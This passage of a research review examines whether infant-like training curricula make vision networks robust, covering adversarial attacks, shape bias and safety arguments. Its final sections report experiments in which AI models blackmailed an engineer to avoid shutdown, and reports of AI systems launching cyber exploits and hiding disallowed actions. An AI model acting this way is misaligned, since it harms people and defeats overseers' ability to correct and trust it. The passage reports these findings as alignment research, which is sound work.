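Videos that circle a single object are much tidier than what a baby sees. Cai and colleagues therefore also trained networks on SAYCam, a collection of head-camera footage from three infants. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), SAYCam contains 478 hours of video, recorded weekly when the infants were about 6 to 32 months old. Cai and colleagues took a two-second clip from every two minutes of one child's recordings, which gave about 35,000 frames, or roughly two hours of video.

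The recordings start at six months, after the heaviest blur has passed. The experiment therefore adds early-infant blur to scenes from later in childhood, when children sit up, walk and handle objects.

The table shows results for SimCLR with ResNet, averaged over three runs. "Shuffled" is CombDiet with the colour and blur stages of its first phase mixed together.

| Test | CombDiet | Shuffled | Standard training |
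|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the child's footage | 63.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% |
| Corruption error on the child's footage | 77.1% | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, 15 categories | 74.6% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Corruption error on ImageNet | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| Shape bias | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 41.1% | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy at judging which object is nearer | 68.6% | 61.8% | 63.9% |

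CombDiet did best on the child's own footage, whether clean or corrupted, and at judging depth, with all four combinations of method and network. It also lowered corruption error on ImageNet pictures for three of the combinations and tied on the fourth. *Supplementary Material for Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) adds that the improvement in corruption error over standard training was statistically significant on all six sets of corrupted pictures, two from this experiment and four from the experiments with CO3D.

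CombDiet gave no consistent benefit on clean ImageNet pictures. It was slightly ahead for two combinations and up to 1.9 points behind for the other two.

The results on shape are weaker still. Cai and colleagues write that their networks have "human-like shape biases" and that these become more pronounced on silhouettes, which are black outlines with no texture. But in the table, the CombDiet network recognized fewer silhouettes than either comparison network. With DINO and ResNet it only tied with standard training, but with DINO and a transformer it scored higher, 62.2% to 51.1%.

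Both shape tests used only the three categories that appeared in both the test pictures and the child's footage. The silhouette scores are all consistent with a set of 30 pictures, which would make the gap between 54.4% and 41.1% about four silhouettes. A network that always gave the same answer would score 33.3% if the categories were equally common, and one of the shuffled networks scored exactly that in all three runs. The silhouette results are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

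The shape bias figures can't be compared with those from other studies, because Cai and colleagues divide a network's shape answers by the number of pictures that any of the three compared networks classified by shape or texture, rather than by the network's own shape and texture answers. This lowers the scores, but it prevents a weak network from scoring highly by giving only a few answers. CombDiet led standard training by 4 points here but by only 0.1 points with DINO and a transformer (19.2% against 19.1%), so it is hard to see a general shift towards shape.

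### Developmental order or neighbouring frames

CombDiet differs from standard training both in having the developmental phase and in its objective, which trains the network to represent neighbouring frames similarly for all 100 epochs. The standard objective compares only copies of the same frame. The drop in corruption error from 85.7% to 77.1% could therefore come entirely from the frame-to-frame objective, rather than from blur, colour or their order.

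Another of the researchers' experiments makes this a serious possibility. They trained CombDiet on CO3D with artificially warped copies of a single frame in place of the real neighbouring frames. Corruption error rose from 58.4% to 73.0%, which is worse than the 64.1% for standard training. When they replaced only every other frame with a warped copy, the error rose to 60.4%. The warped copies may do some harm themselves, but CombDiet clearly depends heavily on real neighbouring frames.

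The shuffled network should show whether order matters, but it is unclear how its second phase of training worked. Cai and colleagues describe that phase as standard training plus the frame-to-frame objective for CombDiet, but only as standard training for the shuffled network. If the shuffled network did train without the objective in that phase, it spent 70% of its training in the same way as the standard network, which would explain why the two scored almost the same on the child's footage. Cai and colleagues conclude instead that disrupting the order removes the benefit of the curriculum. They describe the shuffled network as isolating the effect of order, so they may have kept the objective and not mentioned it.

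With DINO, networks trained with shuffling sometimes largely failed to learn, so comparing them with the others reveals little about robustness. When CO3D was expanded to 50 categories, the shuffled transformer recognized only 16.8% of clean pictures, while CombDiet and standard training both reached about 80%. The shuffled ResNet recognized 50.7%. An engineer would see this as a problem with the training settings and try to fix it before drawing conclusions about order.

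A test on computer-generated toys is more favourable to the method, because the shuffled network learned normally in it. That network recognized 65.7% of clean pictures, almost the same as CombDiet's 66.0%, but its corruption error was 61.5%, compared with 47.1% for CombDiet. If both networks had the same objective and temperatures, this would be some of the best evidence for developmental order from the network experiments.

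The small scale is another reason for caution. The networks trained on tens of thousands of frames, a small fraction of ImageNet's size, in batches of only 64. SimCLR usually works better with much larger batches, because it can then compare each picture with more others. A curriculum may help most when data and batches are small, as augmentation often does.

The length of the developmental phase also changed accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. With SimCLR and a transformer on CO3D, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.8% and then 73.1% as the phase grew from 30% to 50% and 70% of training. Standard training, which has no such phase, reached 75.3%, and its corruption error was about the same as CombDiet's.

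A simple experiment would separate the two explanations. One network would get standard training with the frame-to-frame objective, a second CombDiet, and a third the shuffled version with the objective kept throughout. If the first did as well as the second, engineers could adopt the objective and skip the developmental phase. This result would not be surprising, because blurring a constant share of pictures nearly matched the Visual Acuity Curriculum.

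### Footage in order of the infant's age

Very young babies can't move around much, so their view changes slowly. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes the earliest scenes as dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. Later, as babies sit, reach and crawl, they see more objects in quicker succession.

Sheybani and colleagues tested whether this order helps a network learn. They used head-camera footage from three age groups: 41 hours from ten infants aged 2 to 4 months, 42 hours from ten aged 6 to 8 months, and 40 hours from nine aged 10 to 12 months. Their main network was VideoMAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of short video clips. It trained for 5,000 steps on each group in turn. Other copies trained on the groups in reverse order, on a random mixture of ages, or on footage from adults and then from the two older infant groups.

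The researchers then tested the networks on tasks such as recognizing actions in YouTube videos. In one version of the action-recognition test, the program gives each clip the label of the most similar clip in a labelled set. An untrained network labels 10.7% of the clips correctly.

| Order of footage | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 19.3% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
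| Random mixture of ages | 12.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
| Adults, then older infants | 12.3% | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.7% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

Training in age order worked best, but it finished only 1.4 points ahead of the random mixture. After two stages on the older infants' footage, the network trained in reverse order was no better than an untrained one. It learned nearly everything in the last stage, from the youngest infants' footage. The network trained in age order learned something at every stage, so in effect it had more useful training.

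This suggests that footage from the youngest infants helps a network start learning, and that the advantage may shrink once every network has had enough training. Sheybani and colleagues did find that order mattered less with longer training. When they used AdamW, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the developmental and reversed orders gave similar results on a test with toys. Cai and colleagues used AdamW in all their experiments, so their order effects need another explanation.

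To find out what makes the early footage useful, Sheybani and colleagues removed some of the differences between the age groups' videos. In one version, each clip was a single frame, so nothing moved. In another, they selected frames in which about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge, so that scenes were equally simple at all ages. Both changes greatly reduced the gap between the developmental and reversed orders. The advantage therefore seems to come from slow, simple scenes. Blur does not explain it, because the camera recorded every age group equally sharply.

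That supports Smith and Slone's idea that what babies see forms a natural curriculum, but it is not evidence for the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis. It also does not show that age order makes networks robust, because the study did not test corrupted pictures. Each group had only nine or ten infants, so some of the differences between ages may also reflect particular homes and families.

Age order could matter more for a system that sees its data only once, as a child does. Such a system can't revisit the footage to make up for a poor start, and it may forget its early experience. But Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that self-supervised networks with a small memory of earlier frames can learn about as well from a single pass as from ordinary repeated training. That memory works much like the replay that kept networks tolerant of blur in the experiments with labelled objects.

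## Resistance to adversarial attacks

Adversarial attacks are tailored to a particular network, so resistance to them must be tested separately from resistance to snow or sensor noise. Lu and colleagues attacked networks trained on their developmental visual diet (DVD), and Raj and colleagues attacked networks trained with the Visual Acuity Curriculum. Both curricula made networks harder to fool. But the attacks were weak by current standards, and neither set of results suggests that a curriculum could replace adversarial training, the usual defence. Cai and colleagues list tests of object recognition and depth perception for their video curriculum, but no adversarial attacks.

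### How an attack works

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to increase the loss. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximize loss(x + δ, y), with δ no larger than ε

The attacker's main tool is the gradient. For every colour value in the picture, it gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

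attacked picture = x + ε × sign(gradient)

The attack moves every value in the image up or down by exactly ε, whichever increases the loss. Each change is tiny, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the changes all push the network towards a mistake. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because most of its effects cancel out.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) start each attack from a random point within the limit. After every step, PGD recalculates the gradient and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM because the most harmful direction shifts as the picture changes.

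Most benchmarks limit the change to each value separately. Values usually run from 0 to 1 and an ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so an ε of 1/255 allows a change of one level. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the standard limit for CIFAR-10's small images is 8/255. A common limit for ImageNet is 4/255, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses to rank models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Other attacks limit the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so their ε values are on a different scale.

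### Defences that hide their gradients

A network can withstand gradient attacks without being robust. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network, a very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding. The gradient is then zero, so the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image. Changes that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by trial and error or by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Training alone can have a similar effect if it brings the network's probability for the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, which makes both the loss and the gradient zero.

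A few simple checks can reveal gradient masking. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does, and a large enough ε should bring accuracy down to zero. If random noise lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack of the same size, something is wrong with the attack.

A stricter test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help the attack. A network counts as robust on a picture only if it withstands all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. Its creators, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, used it to retest more than 50 defended models.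 *Auto-ART* reports that earlier tests had overestimated robustness by more than 10 percentage points in most cases.

### Adversarial training as the standard to beat

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training itself. For each batch of pictures, the program attacks the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked pictures correctly. In other words, it looks for the weights that minimize this quantity:

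average over training pictures of [the largest loss(x + δ, y) for any δ no larger than ε]

Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on features that an attacker could easily change. It also takes much more computation, because the program has to build the attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* trained its robust classifiers with three-step PGD, so each weight update took roughly four passes through the network instead of one.

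Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* compared copies of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose steadily, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures gradually fell. *VanillaBench* (2026) studies this loss of accuracy. Adversarially trained networks also need strong tests because TRADES, a well-known variant of the method, can hide gradients under some settings, according to *Auto-ART*.

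### Results for the developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues compared DVD-B, the balanced version of their curriculum, with an ordinary ResNet-50, averaging three training runs of each. They attacked both with FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), a relative of FGSM that normally limits the overall size of the change. These are the accuracies at the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network | DVD-B |
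|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| FGM, ε = 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

Under PGD, DVD-B was more than three times as accurate as the ordinary network. PGD lowered both networks' accuracy slightly more than FGSM did, so the results pass one of the basic checks for hidden gradients. DVD adds nothing to the network, so no extra component could hide the gradients.

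However, the changes to the pictures were extremely small. Lu and colleagues write other limits in the paper as 1/255 and 4/255, which suggests that their pixel values run from 0 to 1. If so, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would undo the attack, because every value would round back to the original. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 is nearly 16 times larger. The FGM setting is no more demanding, because an overall change of 0.3 spread evenly over 150,000 values comes to about 0.0008 per value.

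DVD-B's accuracy on clear ecoset pictures was about 59%, so a change of 0.001 lowered it by roughly 20 points. At that rate, its accuracy would reach zero at about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. This is only a rough guide, because accuracy usually falls more slowly as it gets lower, but it suggests that DVD-B would have little accuracy left at 4/255.

DVD might help mainly against tiny changes because of its contrast step, which gave the most protection. This step deletes faint patterns from the training pictures, and a very small adversarial change is a faint pattern. A network that learned to depend less on faint patterns would resist such a change, but the protection should weaken at larger ε, where the pattern is stronger.

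The versions of DVD that degraded pictures for longer also resisted attacks better. In single runs, DVD-S did best and DVD-P worst, the reverse of their ranking on clear pictures. All three versions beat the ordinary network. Lu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or report attacks on their shuffled-order control.

### DVD compared with adversarial training

Lu and colleagues also report "black-box" attacks. In such attacks, the attacker normally can't see inside the network and has to search for harmful changes by trying pictures and observing the answers. Lu and colleagues instead added random Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, much like the changes in their corruption tests. At the heaviest setting, DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network on Gaussian and uniform noise and about three times as accurate on impulse noise.

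These gains are useful, but we can learn little from them about resistance to an attacker. The noise was also far larger than the changes made by the gradient attacks. If its amplitude of 100 is the overall size of the change, each value typically changed by about 0.26, roughly 260 times the PGD limit.

Lu and colleagues compared DVD with three sets of adversarially trained networks, with perturbation limits of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks withstood gradient attacks well, but DVD-B did better on random noise, with about twice their accuracy on the heaviest impulse noise. It also matched or beat them on most image corruptions, though not on JPEG compression, and its training took less than a quarter of the computation that theirs did. These results favour DVD for systems that have to cope with poor images and are unlikely to be attacked, although the networks with the two larger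 limits were trained only once.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* offers a possible explanation for the weakness on noise. In the study, 14 people and 76 networks classified faint grey pictures with noise added in one range of spatial frequencies at a time. Noise disturbed people only within a band one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per picture. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, and adversarial training widened them further. An adversarially trained network may therefore resist deliberate attacks but still be vulnerable to noise that people would hardly notice.

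Lu and colleagues call DVD a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That is reasonable for noise and many other corruptions, but they haven't shown it for attacks, because the strongest attacks they tested were much weaker than those adversarial training is used to defend against.

### Results for the Visual Acuity Curriculum

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues used PGD with an ε of 2/255 to attack networks trained on CIFAR-10. This ε is about eight times DVD's strongest setting but a quarter of the standard limit for CIFAR-10. The table gives results for ResNet-18.

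| Training method | Clean error | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.43% | 54.31% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 50.37% |
| Curriculum by Smoothing | 5.79% | 46.23% |
| MixUp | 4.40% | 68.01% |
| MixUp with the curriculum | 5.68% | 57.89% |
| AutoAugment | 4.78% | 52.82% |
| AutoAugment with the curriculum | 6.07% | 45.79% |
| Adversarial training | 6.24% | 21.01% |
| Adversarial training with the curriculum | 9.01% | 21.36% |

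The curriculum on its own reduced the success rate of attacks by about 4 percentage points. Curriculum by Smoothing, an earlier method that blurs the network's internal activations instead of its input and gradually reduces the blur, lowered it by 8 points. However, that method also raised the error on corrupted images from 24.60% to 27.87%.

The curriculum also reduced vulnerability to attack when Raj and colleagues combined it with ordinary augmentation. The reduction was largest with MixUp, but MixUp alone had made the network much easier to attack. Even with the curriculum, the MixUp network remained easier to attack than a network with standard training.

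Adversarial training was far more effective than the curriculum, and adding the curriculum to it gave no extra protection. The combination also made nearly 50% more errors on clean pictures than adversarial training alone. If the attack's success rate counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, the network still classified about 74% of all pictures correctly under attack after adversarial training alone, and about 72% after the combination.

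Adversarial training alone also had slightly lower error than the curriculum alone on clean images, and lower error on corrupted images (16.29% versus 17.58%). In Lu and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, adversarially trained networks did worse than DVD on most corruptions. The two studies used different images and different forms of adversarial training, so neither result establishes a general ranking of the methods.

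Raj and colleagues did not report results for adversarial attacks on the network trained with a constant 20% of blurred images. That network was nearly as robust to corruptions as the one trained with the curriculum, and it might be nearly as robust to attacks too. As with DVD, there is no evidence yet that developmental order contributed to the protection.

### Why coarse features don't stop an attacker

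Curricula that teach a network to rely on coarse features may not protect it from adversarial attacks, because attackers adapt their changes to the network. Attacks on ordinary networks consist mostly of fine, high-frequency changes because those networks are sensitive to fine detail. Supporters of these curricula therefore have reason to expect some protection, since a network that relies on coarse features should be able to ignore such changes. But that network's gradient points to coarse changes, so the attacker makes those instead. Shao and colleagues use this adaptation to find out which spatial frequencies a network depends on, by measuring the frequencies in successful attacks.

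The strength of a feature matters more than its coarseness. Suppose a network tells two categories apart by how much brighter the left half of a picture is than the right, which is about as coarse as a feature can be. An attacker with an ε of 4/255 can brighten every pixel on the left and darken every pixel on the right, which changes the difference by 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack fails if the halves typically differ by 0.2, but succeeds if they differ by 0.02. Coarse patterns in natural pictures are often strong, which gives them some advantage, but a network can also rely on weak ones.

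Shao and colleagues tested the idea directly by training ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories, with five runs for each condition. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept one range of spatial frequencies intact and scrambled the other frequencies. Scrambling moves the light and dark stripes of each pattern to random positions, which destroys outlines but preserves the strength of each frequency. They then used PGD to attack the networks on unscrambled test pictures, with ε from 1/255 to 7/255.

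Networks trained to favour coarse patterns were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. In one condition, the mixture of blur levels from Jang and Tong's 2024 study determined which frequencies were preserved. Filtering the pictures is closer to ordinary training with blur than scrambling them is, and Shao and colleagues found no advantage when they filtered them. They did not test a developmental order, but the result makes it less likely that blur protects networks much by teaching them to use coarse features.

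Shao and colleagues also trained networks to favour the narrow band of spatial frequencies that people use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* had suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust. But the networks steered towards the human band became easier to attack, and stronger steering made them easier still. Favouring both the human band and very coarse patterns didn't help either. Steering a network towards a band is not quite the same as narrowing its sensitivity to that band, so the suggestion may still be right in some form.

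Shao and colleagues cite a seemingly contrary result from Zhe Li and others, who improved robustness by building a fixed blur filter into the front of a network. Such a filter changes the gradients that an attacker uses, so some of the improvement may be gradient masking. DVD and the Visual Acuity Curriculum avoid this problem because neither adds a filter to the network.

Shao and colleagues had started from a more successful method, which trains a network's activity to resemble brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Scans of later visual areas produced more robust networks than scans of earlier ones, and pairing the scans with the wrong pictures removed the benefit. These brain-guided networks relied somewhat more on coarse patterns. But the networks that the team had trained directly to favour coarse patterns relied on them far more and gained much less robustness. The preference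 for coarse patterns is therefore more likely to be a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust than the main cause of their robustness.

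## What the findings mean for generalization that matters to safety

Training curricula modelled on infant vision could matter to AI safety in two ways. They might make driverless cars and other machines that act on camera images safer by improving their perception. And if early training has lasting effects, the order of training might influence which goals a model acquires and how it applies them in new situations. The experiments with staged vision are direct evidence about perception but bear on goals only by analogy, because the networks they tested label photographs and don't choose how to act.

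### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Researchers often take a strong shape bias as a sign that a network will perform well on unfamiliar images. The idea goes back to 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on photographs restyled to look like paintings, and both shape bias and robustness to image corruptions rose. But restyling also makes the training images much more varied, and that variety alone could have increased robustness.

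In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations. They turned photographs from 20 ImageNet categories into edge maps, black-and-white outlines with no texture. They trained a ResNet-18 on the edge maps alone for 75 epochs, then on a mixture of edge maps and ordinary photographs for another 75. Before the second stage, they froze the first layer of filters so that later training could not overwrite it.

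This is close to a developmental curriculum with replay and reduced plasticity, although its first stage removes texture rather than detail. Other networks were trained in similar stages on different images. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on 15 corruptions.

| Special training pictures | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias from these figures | Accuracy on corrupted images |
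|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had a lower shape bias than any other specially trained network. All the networks scored about 87% on undamaged photographs, so differences in general ability don't explain the pattern. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

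Part of their argument depends on how they measure shape bias. They count shape answers, which puts the edge-map network (46) ahead of the one trained on repainted photographs (34). The usual ratio puts the edge-map network behind, at 0.75 against 0.94. Their conclusion holds with either measure, because two networks with almost the same ratio, 0.93 and 0.94, differ by six points in accuracy on corrupted images.

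In a further experiment, the researchers took the network trained only on photographs and used blurred pictures to adjust just the numbers that rescale and shift its filters' outputs. Its accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This is not evidence of generalization, because the network was adjusted on the same kind of damage as in the test. It does suggest that ordinary training already produces filters that can handle blur, and that the network gives them too little weight. If so, a network may not need early blur to acquire coarse features.

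A broader study compared 48 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*). Keeping the design fixed matters because some designs are both more shape-biased and more robust than others, which can create a misleading correlation. The training methods included augmentation, adversarial training and learning without labels, but no developmental curriculum. The researchers tested every network on four kinds of generalization:

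- ordinary photographs, including a newer set collected by ImageNet's original procedure
- damaged images, together with natural photographs that networks find unusually hard
- sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects
- images altered by PGD attacks

No measure of how the networks made decisions predicted all four. Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias was associated with better results only on sketches and other renditions, where texture is often missing or misleading. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best on renditions and under attack, and those with a higher bias did worse.

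Reliance on coarse, low-frequency information was a somewhat better predictor. Among networks trained without adversarial training, those that relied on it more tended to do moderately better on everything except ordinary photographs, but individual results varied widely. Across all 48 networks, it was related only to resistance to attacks. Shape bias and reliance on coarse information were also less closely linked than the argument for blur assumes. A network trained on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 0.81, against 0.21 for the standard network, yet it lost a larger share of its accuracy than the standard network did when the researchers filtered out fine detail.

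These findings are correlations, and Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that they can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. Their adversarially trained networks were also very similar to one another. Still, the two studies together indicate that measuring shape bias is a poor substitute for testing robustness directly. Lu and colleagues' DVD curriculum raised both shape bias and robustness, as training on repainted photographs had done, so the increase in shape bias may not be why networks trained with it can recognize damaged images.

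### What a safety argument needs beyond average scores

A safety argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mummadi and colleagues give robotics and autonomous driving as reasons to care about corruption robustness. A car should, for example, recognize a pedestrian in bad weather. But a safety argument needs much more evidence than an average corruption score.

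The average gives every corruption equal weight, whereas the risk on the road depends on how common each condition is and how much harm an error would do:

expected harm = sum over conditions of (share of use × error rate × harm per error)

Suppose system A errs on 10% of images in each of ten conditions, while system B errs on 5% in nine of them and 50% in fog. B has the lower average error, 9.5%, but errs five times as often as A in fog. The Visual Acuity Curriculum shows a milder version of this problem, since it lowered average error but increased errors on images with altered brightness or contrast. A safety argument therefore needs the error rate for each condition, especially the worst, and a limit on where the system may operate if any of these rates is too high.

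Errors in bad conditions also tend to cluster. If a car missed a pedestrian in 10% of video frames and each miss were independent, it would miss the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames about once in ten billion attempts. But fog affects all ten frames in much the same way, so the true risk could be far higher. Benchmarks that score separate photographs can't measure this risk.

Serious failures also have to be rare, and showing that they are takes a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. The 1,000 test photographs that Mummadi and colleagues used therefore could not establish an error rate below about 0.3%, even if a network got every one right. Networks trained with the curricula have far higher error rates on corrupted images, mostly in the tens of per cent.

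Tests on natural shifts matter because the objects, viewpoints, lighting and cameras may all change at once in real use, whereas computer-made corruptions alter a photograph that a network could otherwise recognize. On the unusually hard natural photographs in Gavrikov and Keuper's study, only strongly texture-biased networks improved significantly, contrary to what supporters of shape bias would hope. The best of those networks had a shape bias of just 0.17.

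The study also found that a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted its results on most other tests well, with an average correlation of 0.79. The exceptions were repainted photographs and adversarial attacks. This finding counts against curricula that give up accuracy on clear pictures to gain robustness. Such a curriculum may still be worthwhile for a system that mostly processes damaged images, but a developer would have to show this by testing the system on pictures from the setting where it will be used.

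One curriculum experiment, by Cai and colleagues, came fairly close to testing a natural shift. They trained networks on a single child's head-camera footage and tested them on ImageNet photographs. Their curriculum gave no consistent benefit on undamaged pictures. Even this was a mild test, because feature transfer fits a new classifier to labelled pictures before testing.

Accuracy under attack was unrelated to most other results in the 48 networks. Where someone might deliberately tamper with what a camera sees, a safety argument would need tests with much stronger attacks than researchers have so far used on developmental curricula. It would also have to cover the rest of the machine, since a car has to locate several moving objects and decide how to respond, while these networks mostly name a single object.

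### Whether early training lasts in language models

The question of whether training order shapes goals applies to models that converse or act, and the most direct evidence comes from language models. These learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to make it helpful and safe.

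If early experience automatically had a lasting influence, a model should retain its first language after training switches to another. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* tested this prediction by training two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and then on German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through each set.

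Once training on English stopped, the models rapidly lost almost everything they had learned of it. In another experiment, where the first language was German or Finnish, the models still lost much of it even after 48 passes through it instead of six. Continuing to mix in the first language prevented the loss completely, much as replay kept vision networks tolerant of blur.

The researchers could also protect the first language by making the model less plastic. They changed the loss in the second stage to:

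loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first

A large λ preserved the first language but almost entirely blocked the second, while a small λ let the second develop but didn't preserve the first. This is indirect evidence about values, because knowing a language is a skill and not a goal. But it gives no reason to expect a model to keep what it learned first just because it learned it first.

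In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce training material about conduct. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data from the start or after 20% or 60% of training, and before then used only text they had classed as safe. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In one version, the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag. A comparison model trained only on the safe text.

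The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. With SafeBeam, it generates ten possible answers at once and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag.

| Test of safety | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
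| After fine-tuning to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by computer-optimized text added to requests | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test is the most relevant to whether early training lasts, because harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training. Under ordinary sampling, the models that held up best had started with some safe-only text and received safety data from 20% of the way through training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. They compare this to children learning language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies.

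However, the experiment does not show that the effect of early exposure lasts without further exposure, because once safety data entered the training mixture, it stayed there until the end of pretraining. Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, since the mixture ran for all 600 billion tokens with a 0% start, 480 billion with a 20% start and 240 billion with a 60% start. The researchers point out that more safety data did not always make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But the benefit of more data and the harm of starting too soon could combine to make an intermediate start work best.

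The differences between start times are also uncertain. The reported spread for ordinary sampling comes from five random seeds, while the SafeBeam results have no spread because that method always gives the same answers. This suggests that the researchers pretrained only one model for each start time, and two models pretrained the same way might differ somewhat in safety.

### How far alignment training carries over

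Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* how well this worked for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

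Three million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, even though the conversations looked quite different from the test. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from its training. A good score on the test was therefore a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, just as a high shape bias is a poor guide to robustness.

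Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects of an earlier stage of training lasted through a later one. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The models kept their advantage over one that had not seen the documents. But the rewards also favoured harmless behaviour, so the later stage reinforced the earlier one. Early effects are harder to preserve when a vision network moves from blurred to sharp pictures, because the later stage lacks that reinforcement.

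In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide further evidence that alignment training can generalize. They had AI agents devise training methods to mitigate ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

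Success on such tests has not prevented misbehaviour in real use. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now investigates the causes of such incidents and does basic research on how models generalize. Neither Lindsey's update nor Kutasov and colleagues' experiments test training in a developmental order.

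### The analogy between staged vision and learned values

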